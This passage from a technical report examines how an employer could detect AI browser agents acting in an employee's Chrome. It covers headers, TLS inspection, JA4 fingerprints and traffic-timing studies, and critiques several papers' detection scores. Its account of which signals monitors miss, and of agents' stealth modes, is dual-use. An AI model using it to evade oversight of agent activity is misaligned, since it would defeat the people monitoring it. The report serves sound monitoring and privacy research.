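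User activation exists mainly to stop web pages from opening pop-ups or vibrating phones when nobody is using the page. According to WHATWG's *User interaction*, part of the HTML standard, the browser activates a page when it registers certain types of trusted input event. MDN's *Sticky activation* lists these events as pressing a mouse button, lifting a finger or pen from the screen, and pressing a key other than Escape or a browser shortcut. Moving the mouse or turning its wheel doesn't activate the page. The short-lived form of activation expires within a few seconds.

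A trusted event is one generated by the browser rather than by a script in the page. The browser does not check whether a person caused it. In *Add support for emitting isTrusted=true events from the chrome extension content script* (2023), a Chromium mailing list thread, a developer noted that extensions could produce trusted events through Chrome's debugger interface. CHEQ found that Claude's extension controls Chrome through the same interface. In *Add support for "userActivation" parameter to script evaluation*, jgraham proposed letting automation software switch on user activation when it runs a script, and Firefox 121 added the option.

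These rules lead to the following results:

| Navigation | Sec-Fetch-User |
|---|---|
| The clerk clicks a link | Sent |
| An agent clicks the link with a trusted event, through the debugger | Sent |
| An agent's script calls the link's `click()` function, with no recent trusted input | Omitted |
| The page moves the clerk on by itself after a long wait | Omitted |

The header's presence therefore depends on how the click reached the browser. A missing header may expose an agent that works through page scripts, but the last row shows why it is weak evidence even of that. Kang and colleagues overlook this case and count a navigation without Sec-Fetch-User as a violation that no real browser would produce, reasoning that users start all navigations. A company that adopted their rule would flag clerks when a payment page automatically returned them to the shop.

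Willison's log contains the opposite error. The request from ChatGPT's agent carried Sec-Fetch-User: ?1, along with Sec-Fetch-Site: none, the value for addresses that a user types or opens from a bookmark. Willison had given the agent the address in a prompt, so a person did set the task, but nobody typed or clicked anything in the browser that sent the request. (The request also carried a cryptographic signature that identified ChatGPT.)

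In a bug report on adding these headers to WebKit, the engine behind Safari (van Kesteren, 2022), the developer Patrick Griffis put off work on Sec-Fetch-User and said people at Google had found it "wasn't very reliable". He was reporting their view second-hand and gave no reasons, but it agrees with what the rules imply.

### Page events

Key presses and pointer movements could reveal more about the initiator than any header, but they cross the network only if the site's script sends them. On Kang and colleagues' test site, the script stored events in memory and sent them in batches when the visitor left the page, when the visitor hid the tab, or when more than 5,000 events had built up. A decrypting proxy between the visitor and the site could have read those batches.

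The employer would have to write a separate decoder for each such site, because each site uses its own format and can change it without notice. The reports also arrive late, and on the test site the record of a click could reach the server after the request that the click caused. Many sites collect only page views and clicks, and a click without the pointer's path is weak evidence of whether a person or an agent made it.

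A few reports use a common format. Vekaria and colleagues found that two assistants, Harpa and MaxAI, sent events to the analytics company Mixpanel under names such as chat_ask and command_run, with session identifiers and times. By searching its decrypted traffic for those names, a company could learn whether and when an employee had used an assistant, but not which requests to other sites resulted from that use.

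### Reading the exchange between agent and model

Decryption is most useful on the agent's other stream of traffic, its exchange with the language model. If the proxy can read both what the agent sends and the action that comes back, it may have a direct record of the agent's choice. An invented extract from the agent's toner purchase could look like this:

| Time | Host | What the proxy reads |
|---|---|---|
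| 11:01:12.4 | assistant.example | To the model: the task "Order one TN-24 for the Leeds office" and the text of the product page |
| 11:01:15.9 | assistant.example | From the model: click "Add to basket" |
| 11:01:16.1 | shop.example.com | POST /basket/add, item TN-24 |
| 11:01:17.0 | assistant.example | To the model: the text of the basket page |

Here, the decrypted traffic would show whether the clerk or the agent initiated the request, which the encrypted log cannot. If the clerk had asked a sidebar which toner to buy and then clicked, the model's reply would have been advice in ordinary prose. Instead, the reply is a command to the browser, the matching request follows 0.2 seconds later, and the agent then reports the new page to the model. TLS inspection can therefore sometimes identify the initiator.

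The best published evidence on such traffic is Vekaria and colleagues' study of Chrome extensions. On each of 20 websites, they asked each of the ten assistants to summarize a page and answer a question about it. The traffic contained users' prompts, page text and conversation identifiers. Some assistants sent the page's complete underlying structure, and one, Merlin, also sent what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number on a tax refund page. But these assistants did not click through tasks, and there seems to be no comparable public capture of a working agent's traffic, so the commands in the extract above are an inference from how agents operate.

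The same study shows how a proxy can recognize an extension's requests. Those from the extension's background program carry an Origin header that begins with "chrome-extension://" and includes the extension's identifier, which the company can look up in Chrome's web store. This header value marks the extension's own requests, such as those to its model service. When an agent clicks a link in the shop's page, the request comes from the page and would not normally carry that value.

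A model request is not enough to identify agent activity either. Two of the ten assistants, Sider and Copilot, generated an answer without being asked whenever the user ran a web search, and three others did so in some situations. An analyst who counted every such exchange as agent activity would include many ordinary searches by people.

### From the model's command to the web request

To attribute the basket request to the agent, the company has to store the contents of both streams, because if a scanner reads and discards them, there is nothing left to compare. It also has to decode the vendor's message format and confirm that both streams belong to the same laptop and, ideally, the same browser tab. Then it can check whether the button named in the command appears on the page named in the request's Referer header, and whether the request does what the button should do.

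One click can trigger dozens of requests. The decrypted Referer and Sec-Fetch-Dest headers let the analyst connect images and scripts to the page that loaded them, and then match the whole group to a single command. A request without a matching command is harder to interpret. The clerk may have taken over for one step, the page may have refreshed itself, or the model may have sent several steps in one reply.

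Even someone with complete headers can draw the wrong conclusion from timing alone. About a minute after ChatGPT's agent visited Willison's test page, crawlers from the search engines Bing and Yandex arrived at the same address. A Cloudflare feature that was switched on in Willison's account had notified the search engines of the new content, but Willison at first thought that ChatGPT had leaked the address.

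The exchange with the model may also be missing from the decrypted record, for several reasons:

- **Certificate problems.** Some apps use certificate pinning, which means that they accept only particular certificates or keys and reject the proxy's. Browsers generally make an exception for roots that an administrator has installed, so pinning mainly affects separate desktop and phone apps. A framework written in Python often has its own list of trusted authorities, and its calls to the model fail until a developer adds the company's root or the company exempts the service.
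- **Processing on the provider's servers.** Nine of the ten assistants sent the user's request to their own servers, which then contacted a model. The proxy can read only the first of these messages. If an agent's provider plans the task on its servers, the laptop may receive bare commands without the reasoning behind them.
- **Models on company machines.** An agent that uses a model on the same laptop, as GPT Researcher can, sends nothing to a model service for the proxy to decrypt.
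- **Unmanaged devices.** Inspection normally fails on employees' own phones, which lack the company's root certificate.

Decryption can sometimes show the company what an assistant was asked to do on its provider's servers. When Vekaria and colleagues asked Perplexity's extension to summarize a page, it sent only the page's address, and Perplexity's server apparently fetched the page itself. The proxy would not record that fetch, but the decrypted message would contain the address. Similarly, if the clerk gives a cloud agent its task through a decrypted connection, the company can read the instruction to buy toner even though the agent's requests to the shop bypass the proxy.

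Suppose agents run 50 of 1,000 sessions and, because of these gaps, the decrypted exchange with the model identifies only 60% of them, with no false alarms. The company finds 30 agent sessions and can be confident in each one, because a matching command is strong evidence of an agent. The absence of a matching command is only moderate evidence of a person, and the other 970 sessions still include 20 run by agents, or about 2%. If nothing else separates the two kinds of session, the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.6, and the best possible accuracy with equal numbers of human and agent sessions is 80%.

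### How much companies decrypt

There appear to be no good current figures for the share of company traffic that proxies decrypt. Surveys by firms that sell inspection products are a weak substitute because those firms have an interest in the answer. The best-known measurement, *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017), is nearly ten years old. Durumeric and colleagues looked for connections whose TLS handshake did not match the browser named in the User-Agent header. They detected interception in 4.0% of connections to Firefox's update servers, 6.2% of those to a group of shopping sites and 10.9% of those from the United States to Cloudflare. These figures include interception by antivirus programs on home computers, so they do not show how much traffic companies decrypt.

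Chrome has since started shuffling part of its ClientHello, so anyone repeating the count would need a newer fingerprinting method such as JA4, which sorts the shuffled part before computing the fingerprint. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, uses temporary keys for each connection, so a company cannot decrypt recorded traffic with a server's long-term private key, which older versions sometimes allowed.

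*Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, a 2025 guide from the US standards agency NIST, demonstrates ways to keep TLS 1.3 traffic readable, including passive decryption, in which a monitor obtains the keys and decrypts a copy of the traffic, and "break and inspect", another name for TLS inspection. A company can collect keys from its own servers but not from an outside shop's, so to read ordinary web browsing it has to intercept the connection or collect the keys from the laptop.

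Interception also creates security risks. Anyone who steals the company's signing key can impersonate almost any website to the company's laptops, and anyone who breaks into the proxy may be able to read staff passwords. The browser must also rely on the proxy to check the website's real certificate. Durumeric and colleagues judged that interception had weakened security in 97% of the intercepted connections to Firefox's servers, 54% of those to Cloudflare and 32% of those to the shopping sites. Products have had years to improve, so these percentages may no longer hold, but the basic risk remains. CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) pointed administrators to official advice on the risks of inspection and how to reduce them.

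Companies therefore often leave some traffic encrypted. They may exempt banks and health services to protect employees' privacy or comply with the law, as well as apps that stop working under inspection. For finding agents, whether a company exempts AI services matters more than how much traffic it decrypts overall. A company could decrypt 95% of its traffic and still miss the commands in the toner example if it exempted the one host that carried them.

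An AI service can also undermine an exemption for another site. Suppose the company leaves a health portal encrypted but decrypts an AI assistant's traffic. If an employee asks the assistant to summarize a medical record, the assistant may send the record's text to its server over the decrypted connection, and the company would then hold data it had promised not to read. Vekaria and colleagues found that several assistants sent medical details from a university health portal to their servers. The company can avoid collecting such data by exempting the assistant too, but it would then lose its best evidence of which requests an agent made.

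## Experiments on TLS handshakes and HTTP headers

So far, this report has argued from Chrome's design that a TLS fingerprint cannot separate the clerk from a local agent, since both use Chrome's network code and therefore send Chrome's ClientHello. Three studies from 2026 provide measurements to check this against. Each reports high scores for telling bots or agents from ordinary visitors, which a company might take as a reason to buy a fingerprinting product. Whether it should depends on how the researchers collected and labeled their data, because the human and automated traffic often differed in ways unrelated to who was clicking.

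### From ClientHello to JA4

All three studies use JA4, a method that the company FoxIO released in September 2023. It condenses a ClientHello into a short code with three parts. Bocharov and Martinetti, in *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, explain the code for Chrome on Linux:

```
t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_02713d6af862
```

| Piece | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | TLS over TCP (a q would mean QUIC) |
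| 13 | TLS 1.3, the highest version the client supports |
| d | The SNI field contains a domain name |
| 15 | Number of cipher suites the client offers |
| 16 | Number of extensions |
| h2 | First application protocol on the client's list, here HTTP/2 |
| 8daaf6152771 | Shortened hash of the sorted list of cipher suites |
| 02713d6af862 | Shortened hash of the sorted list of extensions, combined with the signature algorithms |

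A cipher suite is a combination of encryption algorithms, and an extension is an optional field of the ClientHello, such as the SNI. A hash is a fixed-length summary of a list. The same list always produces the same hash, but adding one cipher suite changes the hash completely.

JA4 sorts the TLS extensions, which undoes Chrome's shuffling of them. With the older method, JA3, that shuffling gave the same browser a new fingerprint on each connection. JA4 also skips GREASE values, random placeholders that browsers insert so that servers are built to ignore unknown options. The source code of Suricata, an open-source network sensor, includes the SNI and the list of application protocols in the number of extensions but leaves them out of the hash. The last part of the fingerprint is therefore the same whether a program opens a site by name or by IP address.

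Suricata computes the JA4 fingerprint from a copy of the packets. Apache Traffic Server's *JA4 Fingerprint Plugin* computes it at a proxy and logs it with the client's IP address for each TLS connection the server receives.

The programmers of the browser or its TLS library choose everything that goes into a JA4 code, so the code doesn't depend on the user, the page or the reason for the visit. According to APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023), a program written in Go will probably have the same JA4 code as other Go programs, and the same holds for Python and Java, while products such as Slack have their own. Cloudflare's network received more than 500 million User-Agent strings a day but only about 15 million JA4 codes, or roughly 30 strings per code.

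One program can also have several fingerprints. Chrome offers different options over QUIC than over TCP, and it adds an extension when it resumes an earlier session with a site. Fingerprints also change when the software is updated. Bocharov and Martinetti recall customers who blocked an unfamiliar JA3 fingerprint and then discovered that it belonged to a new browser release. They also warn that one program can imitate another's fingerprint, so a perfect match with Chrome does not prove that the program is Chrome.

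### A detector trained on the word "bot"

Jarad and Bıçakcı used 227,404 records from JA4DB, a community database of fingerprints, to train and test two machine-learning models, XGBoost and CatBoost. Some of the records came from known programs that contributors ran in a laboratory, and others came from live traffic. They removed well-known crawlers such as Googlebot and kept a fifth of the remaining records for testing. CatBoost did slightly better than XGBoost. It detected 9,842 of the 10,043 bots in the test set and wrongly flagged 336 of the 29,037 benign records, for an F1 score of 0.9734.

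The labels make this score hard to interpret. A record counted as a bad bot if its application field contained "bot" and as benign otherwise. But the model's listed inputs also include the application field, along with the parts of the JA4 code, the operating system and the device type. A model given this field can determine the label from it without using the handshake.

Some evidence suggests that the models did not use the application field, or used it only partly. A model that used it fully should have made almost no mistakes, yet CatBoost made 537. When Jarad and Bıçakcı discuss which inputs mattered most to XGBoost, they list the cipher-suite hash first, then the numbers of cipher suites and extensions, and do not mention the application field. Perhaps they dropped it before training. A second run that clearly excluded it would settle the question.

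Such a run would still leave the labels weak. Under this rule, malware called Qakbot is a bot and malware called Sliver is benign, as is a Python script whose entry says only "Python". The random split adds another doubt. If several records share a fingerprint, some can end up in the training set and others in the test set, and a model can then score well by remembering codes it has already met. (The class counts also add up to 3,425 more than the total. Judging by the size of the test set, the benign count is the wrong one.)

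Whatever produced the score, it has no bearing on the clerk's laptop, because the study labeled no record as an AI agent and did not check that a person was behind the benign ones. Its table rates JA4 "High" against scripts and "Low / None" against the automation of a real browser, which is consistent with its threat model. The study better supports using JA4 more modestly, to notice a script on a network where most clients are browsers.

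### Six agents, thirty people and one laptop

Kang and colleagues used a framework called MARK to compare AI agents with people. Their test site had seven pages with small tasks, such as entering an email address, finding a button that appears only under the pointer, and waiting for a delayed message. Six agent systems (AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and the computer-use versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT) each went through the pages 30 times. Thirty people each went through them once, and three conventional crawlers (Heritrix, Nutch and Scrapy) each made 30 visits.

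The researchers then trained a classifier made of 200 randomized decision trees to identify the visitor. In each of 30 rounds, they held back one visit from every class and tested the classifier on those visits. They repeated this for four kinds of evidence: 9 measures of request timing, 36 of TLS and HTTP/2, 35 of HTTP headers and 108 of page events. The F1 scores were as follows.

| Visitor | Timing | TLS | HTTP headers | Page events |
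|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.542 | 0.966 | 0.952 | 1.000 |
| AutoGen | 0.716 | 0.565 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Browser Use | 0.750 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT | 0.949 | 0.462 | 0.439 | 1.000 |
| Claude | 0.903 | 0.484 | 0.556 | 1.000 |
| Gemini | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Skyvern | 0.793 | 0.984 | 0.966 | 1.000 |
| Three crawlers | 0.984 to 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Not tested |
| Average | 0.852 | 0.744 | 0.790 | 1.000 |

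Gemini scored zero on TLS and headers because the classifier never identified it correctly from either, which Kang and colleagues attribute to its close resemblance to Claude and ChatGPT. A low score in this table therefore does not mean that an agent passed for a person, and an employer who only wants to know whether an agent was at work could tolerate the confusion between agents. The averages also overstate the strength of the network evidence, because three of the ten classes are crawlers, which do not use a browser. Without them, the averages drop to 0.793 for timing, 0.635 for TLS and 0.699 for headers.

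The row for people matters most to an employer, and its TLS score of 0.966 seems to contradict the argument about fingerprints. If a handshake contains nothing about the user, the classifier should not have been able to pick out people so reliably. The likely explanation is in the paper's ethics section. The researchers kept participants' addresses out of the logs by having them use the researchers' own laptop. The classifier could therefore have learned to recognize that laptop's browser and processor, and it would have labeled the visits human no matter who was clicking.

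Kang and colleagues partly tested this by removing the features most likely to reveal the source of a visit, including the JA3 and JA4 codes, the User-Agent and the client hints. The score for people fell from 0.966 to 0.836 on TLS and from 0.952 to 0.938 on headers. Both scores are still high, but the remaining features also describe software and machines. Finding out whether any part of the score comes from the person would require testing people and agents with the same browser on the same laptop.

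### A clue to the processor

The TLS feature that Kang and colleagues call the most powerful, the order of cipher suites, can reflect the machine an agent runs on rather than the agent itself. Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, offers three cipher suites for TLS 1.3, two based on AES and one on ChaCha20. It chooses their order according to the hardware, because AES is fast on processors with built-in instructions for it and ChaCha20 suits those without. AutoGen, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT put ChaCha20 first in at least 93% of cases, while Browser Use and Skyvern put AES first. The researchers accept that this difference probably comes from the computers or virtual machines that hosted the agents. If Skyvern moved to the machine that ran Claude, it would probably put ChaCha20 first.

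The clerk and an agent in the clerk's Chrome use the same processor, so their handshakes list cipher suites in the same order. But if a laptop with AES hardware starts to send handshakes that list ChaCha20 first, a second browser may be running on it inside a virtual machine that hides the AES instructions. A company has to keep the raw ClientHello to notice this, because JA4 sorts the cipher suites before hashing them.

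The frameworks' side traffic is a more practical clue. About 14% of Skyvern's connections and 7% of AutoGen's had a JA4 fingerprint that differed from the dominant browser fingerprint, apparently because a separate program sent some of the requests. A passive sensor could detect a laptop contacting the same shop from Chrome and from a scripting library within a few seconds. This method would not have detected Claude, which used only the browser.

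The layer that MARK labels TLS also includes features that a passive sensor cannot measure. Some of the 36 features are HTTP/2 settings, which the browser sends after encryption has begun. One of these is a priority weight, which was 220 for Browser Use and 256 for the other five agents, and this difference helped make Browser Use recognizable. A passive sensor would therefore have less information than the classifier that averaged 0.744.

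### Headless browsers and other header anomalies

The HTTP headers gave several agents away more plainly. The figures below are percentages of each agent's requests.

| Agent | Client hints name headless Chrome | Accept-Language present | User-Agent contradicts client hints | Sec-Fetch headers break the researchers' rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 93 | 3 | 93 | 0 |
| Browser Use | 0 | 100 | 0 | 89 |
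| ChatGPT | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skyvern | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Browsers send the Accept-Language header to indicate the user's preferred languages. APNIC treats its absence as a clear sign that no person is using the program. In this test, that rule would have caught four agents but missed Browser Use and Skyvern, which always sent the header. AutoGen's headers were also inconsistent, with a User-Agent that usually identified it as Microsoft Edge and client hints that identified it as headless Chrome. Browser Use's most common User-Agent also identified it as headless Chrome, although its client hints did not. Browser Use's 89% in the last column is less certain evidence because the researchers' rules also count some legitimate navigations as violations. Skyvern most closely resembled an ordinary browser.

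A company that decrypts its traffic could search for all of these anomalies and should expect to find automation. It would also find fixed scripts that run in headless Chrome without AI.

MARK's results may not apply to agents that employees use in their everyday browser, because none of the six agents it tested appears to have run in one. The Claude system in the test was Anthropic's computer-use tool for developers, which acts through whatever browser the developer supplies, so the headless browser may have come from the test setup rather than from Anthropic. Kang and colleagues take the close match between Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT as a hint that the three share infrastructure, but it could equally mean that all three ran in the same kind of test browser.

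Their finding on header order also needs caution. For ChatGPT, 209 of 210 page requests had a unique header order, and the results for other agents were similar. Logging is a more likely cause than the researchers' suggestion that agents rearrange the headers to suit the user's intent, because the model only chooses the click and the browser then writes the headers. The test server ran on Go, whose standard web library stores headers in a structure that returns them in random order, so a log built from it would make any visitor's headers look shuffled. A company that wants to use this clue should first check the header order in its own logs of visits it knows to be human.

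### Timing and page events on the test site

The timing results reversed the TLS pattern. The classifier recognized several agents well by their timing. ChatGPT sent its requests in bursts between long pauses, Claude was fast and regular, and Gemini was slow and regular. People had the lowest score, 0.542. This result is harder to attribute to the use of a shared laptop, which should distort timing less than it distorts handshakes or headers. It is unclear from the score whether the classifier mostly mistook people for agents or agents for people.

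Classification by timing also needs a long record of requests. Given only the first few requests of a visit, the classifier had an average F1 score of about 0.3 from timing. The researchers also expect the timing patterns to change with the task and the website. In 7 of its 30 runs, ChatGPT took around 700 seconds, far longer than in the rest.

Page events identified every visitor correctly, partly because of how the agents work. Skyvern and AutoGen filled in text fields with almost no key presses because their tools insert the text directly, while Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT typed each character. Wang and colleagues also found behavior more revealing than browser attributes on their own test site.

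The perfect score may also have causes specific to this experiment. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the page with the delayed message in all 30 runs, and the page-event features include which pages a visitor opened, so the unfinished task may account for part of the score. Thirty people are too few to establish that a detector makes no mistakes. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of people would make no errors on 30 people about 4% of the time, but would raise about 95 false alarms in a company with 950 human sessions.

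### People and agents on the same machines

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the comparison that MARK lacks. In January and February 2026, the researchers sent six agents to a group of test sites. Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI and OpenClaw (an open-source agent that worked in the user's own Chrome) ran on two Linux machines. ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern ran in the cloud, and Browser Use ran in both places. The researchers also made 40 visits by hand from the same two machines, half in Chrome and half in Firefox. Including visits by conventional scripts and automation frameworks, they had 1,383 usable visits.

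Chrome 144 produced only three JA4 codes in the manual visits, and it produced no others when agents browsed with it on the same machines.

| Visitor in Chrome 144 | QUIC, new session | QUIC, resumed session | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude for Chrome | 46 | 75 | 3 |
| OpenClaw | 45 | 65 | 0 |
| Browser Use, local | 73 | 37 | 20 |

This is direct evidence that a TLS fingerprint identifies the software. If a sensor had a list of agents' JA4 codes, any entry for Claude would also match a person. Selenium and Playwright, two automation frameworks that involve no language model, produced the same three codes when they drove Chrome or Chromium. OpenClaw once fetched a page with a Python program instead of the browser, and the code changed to one that the researchers also recorded for the command-line tool curl.

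The proportions in the table differ, which counts against the claim that handshakes contain no information. The person used TCP in 9 of 20 visits and Claude in 3 of 124. Taken at face value, these counts give a total variation distance (TV) of 0.43, enough for 71% accuracy if human and Claude visits were equally common. But Chrome tends to use QUIC once it has detected that a site supports it, and can resume a session only after an earlier visit, so the gap probably reflects the order and spacing of the visits. Much of the gap should also disappear behind an ordinary forward proxy, because CONNECT tunnels carry TCP.

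Cloud agents were easier to recognize. ChatGPT Agent had the same code in all 65 of its visits, with 28 cipher suites and 12 extensions, and no other tool shared it. Fayolle and colleagues mark the main code of Browser Use's cloud service as unique to that service, but Bocharov and Martinetti published the same code for ordinary Chrome on Linux. The code was unique in the first data set only because Fayolle's team used a more recent copy of Chrome. A company that blocked the code to stop Browser Use could also block staff with an older browser.

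The researchers then trained a classifier to identify each tool, leaving out the simplest scripts. They tested it on a fifth of the visits and averaged the results over ten random splits.

| Evidence | F1 score |
|---|---|
| TLS (JA4 only) | 0.415 |
| IP address and network | 0.540 |
| IP and TLS | 0.791 |
| Browser data, including HTTP headers | 0.931 |
| All of these | 0.993 |

The high score for IP and TLS together comes largely from the cloud agents, which the classifier identified perfectly. A company's network monitor would not see those agents' requests, because they never cross the company's network. The local tools still overlapped because they shared the researchers' machines and internet connections, as the clerk and a local agent do.

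With all the evidence combined, the classifier could tell the six agents from people almost without error. Most of that success came from the browser data, which scored 0.931. This data includes HTTP headers and values that a script reads inside the browser, such as screen size, permissions and the number of processor cores. The headers contributed little to separating a person from the agents in Chrome 144. The most common User-Agent string was identical for the person, Claude, OpenClaw and local Browser Use, and Claude shared a cookie with the manual visits.

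Some of the remaining differences had little to do with agents. The most common screen size was 2560 by 1440 pixels in the manual visits and 1920 by 1080 for Claude, OpenClaw and local Browser Use, perhaps only because the person had a larger monitor. Half of the manual visits used Firefox, and none of the six AI agents used it. A better clue was that local Browser Use's browser denied most permissions by default, a setting that belongs to the framework. The 0.993 figure accurately describes this data set, but with only 40 manual visits, all by the researchers, it does not establish that a website could tell the clerk from Claude in the same copy of Chrome.

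Agents that disguised their traffic were easier to detect than agents that didn't. In its stealth mode, Crawl4AI sent a User-Agent for Chrome 95 on Windows, although it was running Chromium 145 on Linux, and it added fake Referer headers that pointed to other websites. An employer that decrypts the traffic can check each User-Agent more easily than a website can, because it usually knows which operating system and browser version each of its laptops runs.

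### Which results reach a company's monitors

All the evidence in MARK and in the study by Fayolle and colleagues comes from the website's side of the connection, and much of it is unavailable to an employer.

| Evidence | Passive sensor | Decrypting proxy | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| JA4 code and cipher order | Readable, unless ECH hides the real ClientHello | Readable on the laptop's side | Readable, but it describes the proxy if the company decrypts |
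| HTTP/2 settings | Hidden | Readable on the laptop's side | Readable, with the same exception |
| User-Agent, client hints, Accept-Language | Hidden | Readable | Readable |
| Timing of requests | Estimated from packets | Measured | Measured, for its own pages only |
| Screen size, permissions, page events | Hidden | Readable only if the site's script sends them in a form the company can decode | Readable |

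Local agents in Chrome had the same JA4 codes as people in Chrome, and this negative result is the one that carries over most reliably to a passive sensor. The sensor can still detect scripts, along with the side traffic of frameworks such as Skyvern and AutoGen. MARK's score of 0.966 for people does not carry over, because on a company's network the classifier would learn to label an employee's laptop as human and would keep doing so while an agent was using it to shop.

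Decryption also makes the header anomalies visible, which could expose a headless browser on the server behind svc-purchasing or a crawler that misreports its operating system. For an agent in the clerk's everyday Chrome, the closest published comparison is between Claude and the manual visits, which had matching User-Agents.

The highest scores, MARK's 1.000 and the 0.993 for all layers combined, depend on scripts that the researchers placed in their own pages. An employer can add such scripts to websites it runs, such as an internal purchasing portal. It cannot add them to shop.example.com unless its proxy inserts a script into the shop's decrypted pages, which would amount to monitoring the browser as well as the network.

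## Experiments on timing, volume and sequence of destinations

A TLS fingerprint comes from the first message of a connection, but an observer can also record the time, direction and size of every packet that follows. Host names also show the order in which a laptop contacts different sites. Experiments on this data have produced the best evidence that encrypted traffic can reveal what an agent is doing. But most of them tested whether a classifier could tell one agent or task from another, and very few included any human browsing.

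### From packets to a prediction

Packet captures vary in length, but most traffic classifiers need inputs of a fixed size, so researchers first convert each capture into a set number of measurements, called features. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method named AgentPrint, which divides each capture into 1,800 time slices of equal length and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each slice. This gives 7,200 features per capture, whatever its length.

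Suppose a browser sends two packets of 600 and 1,400 bytes, receives a short acknowledgement, waits, and then receives three packets with 2,150 bytes in all. With slices of a tenth of a second, the features could be:

| Slice (seconds) | Packets sent | Bytes sent | Packets received | Bytes received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.1 | 2 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 120 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
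| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2,150 |

The empty slice is useful too, because the length of a pause can indicate what the server is doing.

The researchers label each capture with the correct answer, such as the agent's name, and train a program on most of the captures. Training adjusts the program's internal weights until its answers fit the labels. AgentPrint uses a convolutional neural network, which looks for patterns across neighbouring slices, such as a long pause followed by a burst. Zhang and colleagues trained the program on 80% of the captures, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the remaining 10%, then averaged the results over ten such splits.

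A classifier can only output one of its labels, so if every label is the name of an agent, it will assign traffic to an agent even when the traffic comes from a person reading the news.

### Fifty agents on one website

AgentPrint's agents were GPTs, customized versions of ChatGPT for jobs such as drawing diagrams or finding scientific papers. The user types a request into a web page, and OpenAI's servers run the GPT's tools. The captures therefore contain the conversation between the user's browser and a hosted agent, along with anything else the browser loaded. The agent's own requests to other sites leave from OpenAI's servers, just as a cloud agent's requests leave from its provider's servers.

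Zhang and colleagues picked 50 popular GPTs, prepared 150 prompts for each and kept 7,311 traffic captures. Some patterns are visible by eye. A web search produced one burst of traffic for the retrieval and another for the summary. With a diagram GPT, traffic flowed while the GPT wrote a description, paused while an outside service drew the picture, and resumed with several more requests from the browser.

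The F1 scores for naming the right GPT were:

| Traffic used | Only the 50 known GPTs | Unknown GPTs included |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to ChatGPT | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| All traffic during the conversation | 0.866 | 0.848 |

Researchers call the test with only known agents "closed-world" and the test with unknown ones "open-world". In the open-world test, which used 428 captures from 166 other GPTs, the classifier also had to decide whether it knew the agent. A random guess among 50 agents would be right 2% of the time, so packet sizes and timing clearly contain a lot of information about the agent. Another classifier sorted conversations into five types of behaviour, such as generating an image, calling an outside service or answering in plain text. The main text reports an F1 score of 0.924, but the appendix gives 88.9% for what appears to be the same test.

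The gain from using all traffic is partly an artifact of the test setup. When a GPT's reply contained a link, the test program followed it half the time, and Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gain to these visits. On a company network, such visits would depend on whether the employee clicked the link.

None of these scores measures how well traffic separates agents from people. Every capture involved an agent, and the "user" was always a Selenium script. The researchers also assumed that the user talked to one agent at a time and did nothing else on the web. Even in the open-world data, only about one capture in 18 came from unknown GPTs. In an office, nearly all traffic would be unknown to the classifier, and most of it would have nothing to do with GPTs.

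The plain-text category comes closest to an employer's problem of distinguishing a clerk chatting with an assistant from an agent at work. The classifier usually recognized plain conversations, though it confused some with conversations that led to a link. But a local agent's traffic should look different from a GPT's. A packet sensor might recognize the agent's exchange with its model because large uploads steadily alternate with small replies. Zhang and colleagues expect that agents that stream the user's screen to a model could reveal behaviour through their uploads, but they did not test one.

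They also tried to infer people's occupations from the GPTs they use. For 49 real participants, the correct group of occupations was among the method's top three guesses 69.1% of the time. Always guessing the three most common groups would have scored almost as well, at 67%, because 33 of the 49 participants belonged to them. The data came from a questionnaire in which participants ranked GPTs, not from traffic, and the researchers then added simulated identification errors.

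### What a list of domains gives away

In August 2025, Jeong and colleagues published a study of research agents that run on the user's machine. They found that the domains an agent visits can reveal much of what the user asked. A company can repeat their main experiment without packet captures.

In this test, GPT Researcher ran 163 search topics from three public collections and visited an average of 65 to 78 domains per topic, depending on the collection. The study of personal traits used a different agent, AutoGen, which acted on behalf of 50 invented people and contacted an average of 144 domains. The two counts are not comparable because AutoGen's log included every advertising and tracking host that the browser contacted, while GPT Researcher's log listed the sources it had visited. A person who opens a few news pages may also contact dozens of advertising hosts, so a count of 144 domains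 does not by itself indicate an agent.

To recover a prompt, the researchers showed GPT-4o five examples, each with a list of domains and the prompt that produced it. They then gave it a new list and asked it to write the prompt. GPT-4 compared the guess with the original and scored the match from 0 to 1. On 20 test prompts, the average score was 0.770 for the purpose of the request and 0.735 for the type of source it called for.

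These two scores are the basis for the paper's claim that the attack recovers over 73% of a prompt's "functional and domain knowledge". The figure is a similarity rating, not the share of words recovered or prompts guessed correctly. The match on the specific subject was lower, at 0.520, so an observer might learn that someone was comparing medical treatments without learning which ones.

Jeong and colleagues repeated the test with more information, with less, and with noise:

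| What the observer has | Purpose | Type of source |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | 0.770 | 0.735 |
| All domains and their timing | 0.725 | 0.695 |
| Full page addresses | 0.810 | 0.805 |
| 60% of the domains | 0.765 | 0.730 |
| 10% of the domains | 0.610 | 0.555 |
| 2% of the domains | 0.345 | 0.410 |
| All domains, plus those of five decoy tasks | 0.565 | 0.590 |
| The same, in shuffled order | 0.650 | 0.695 |

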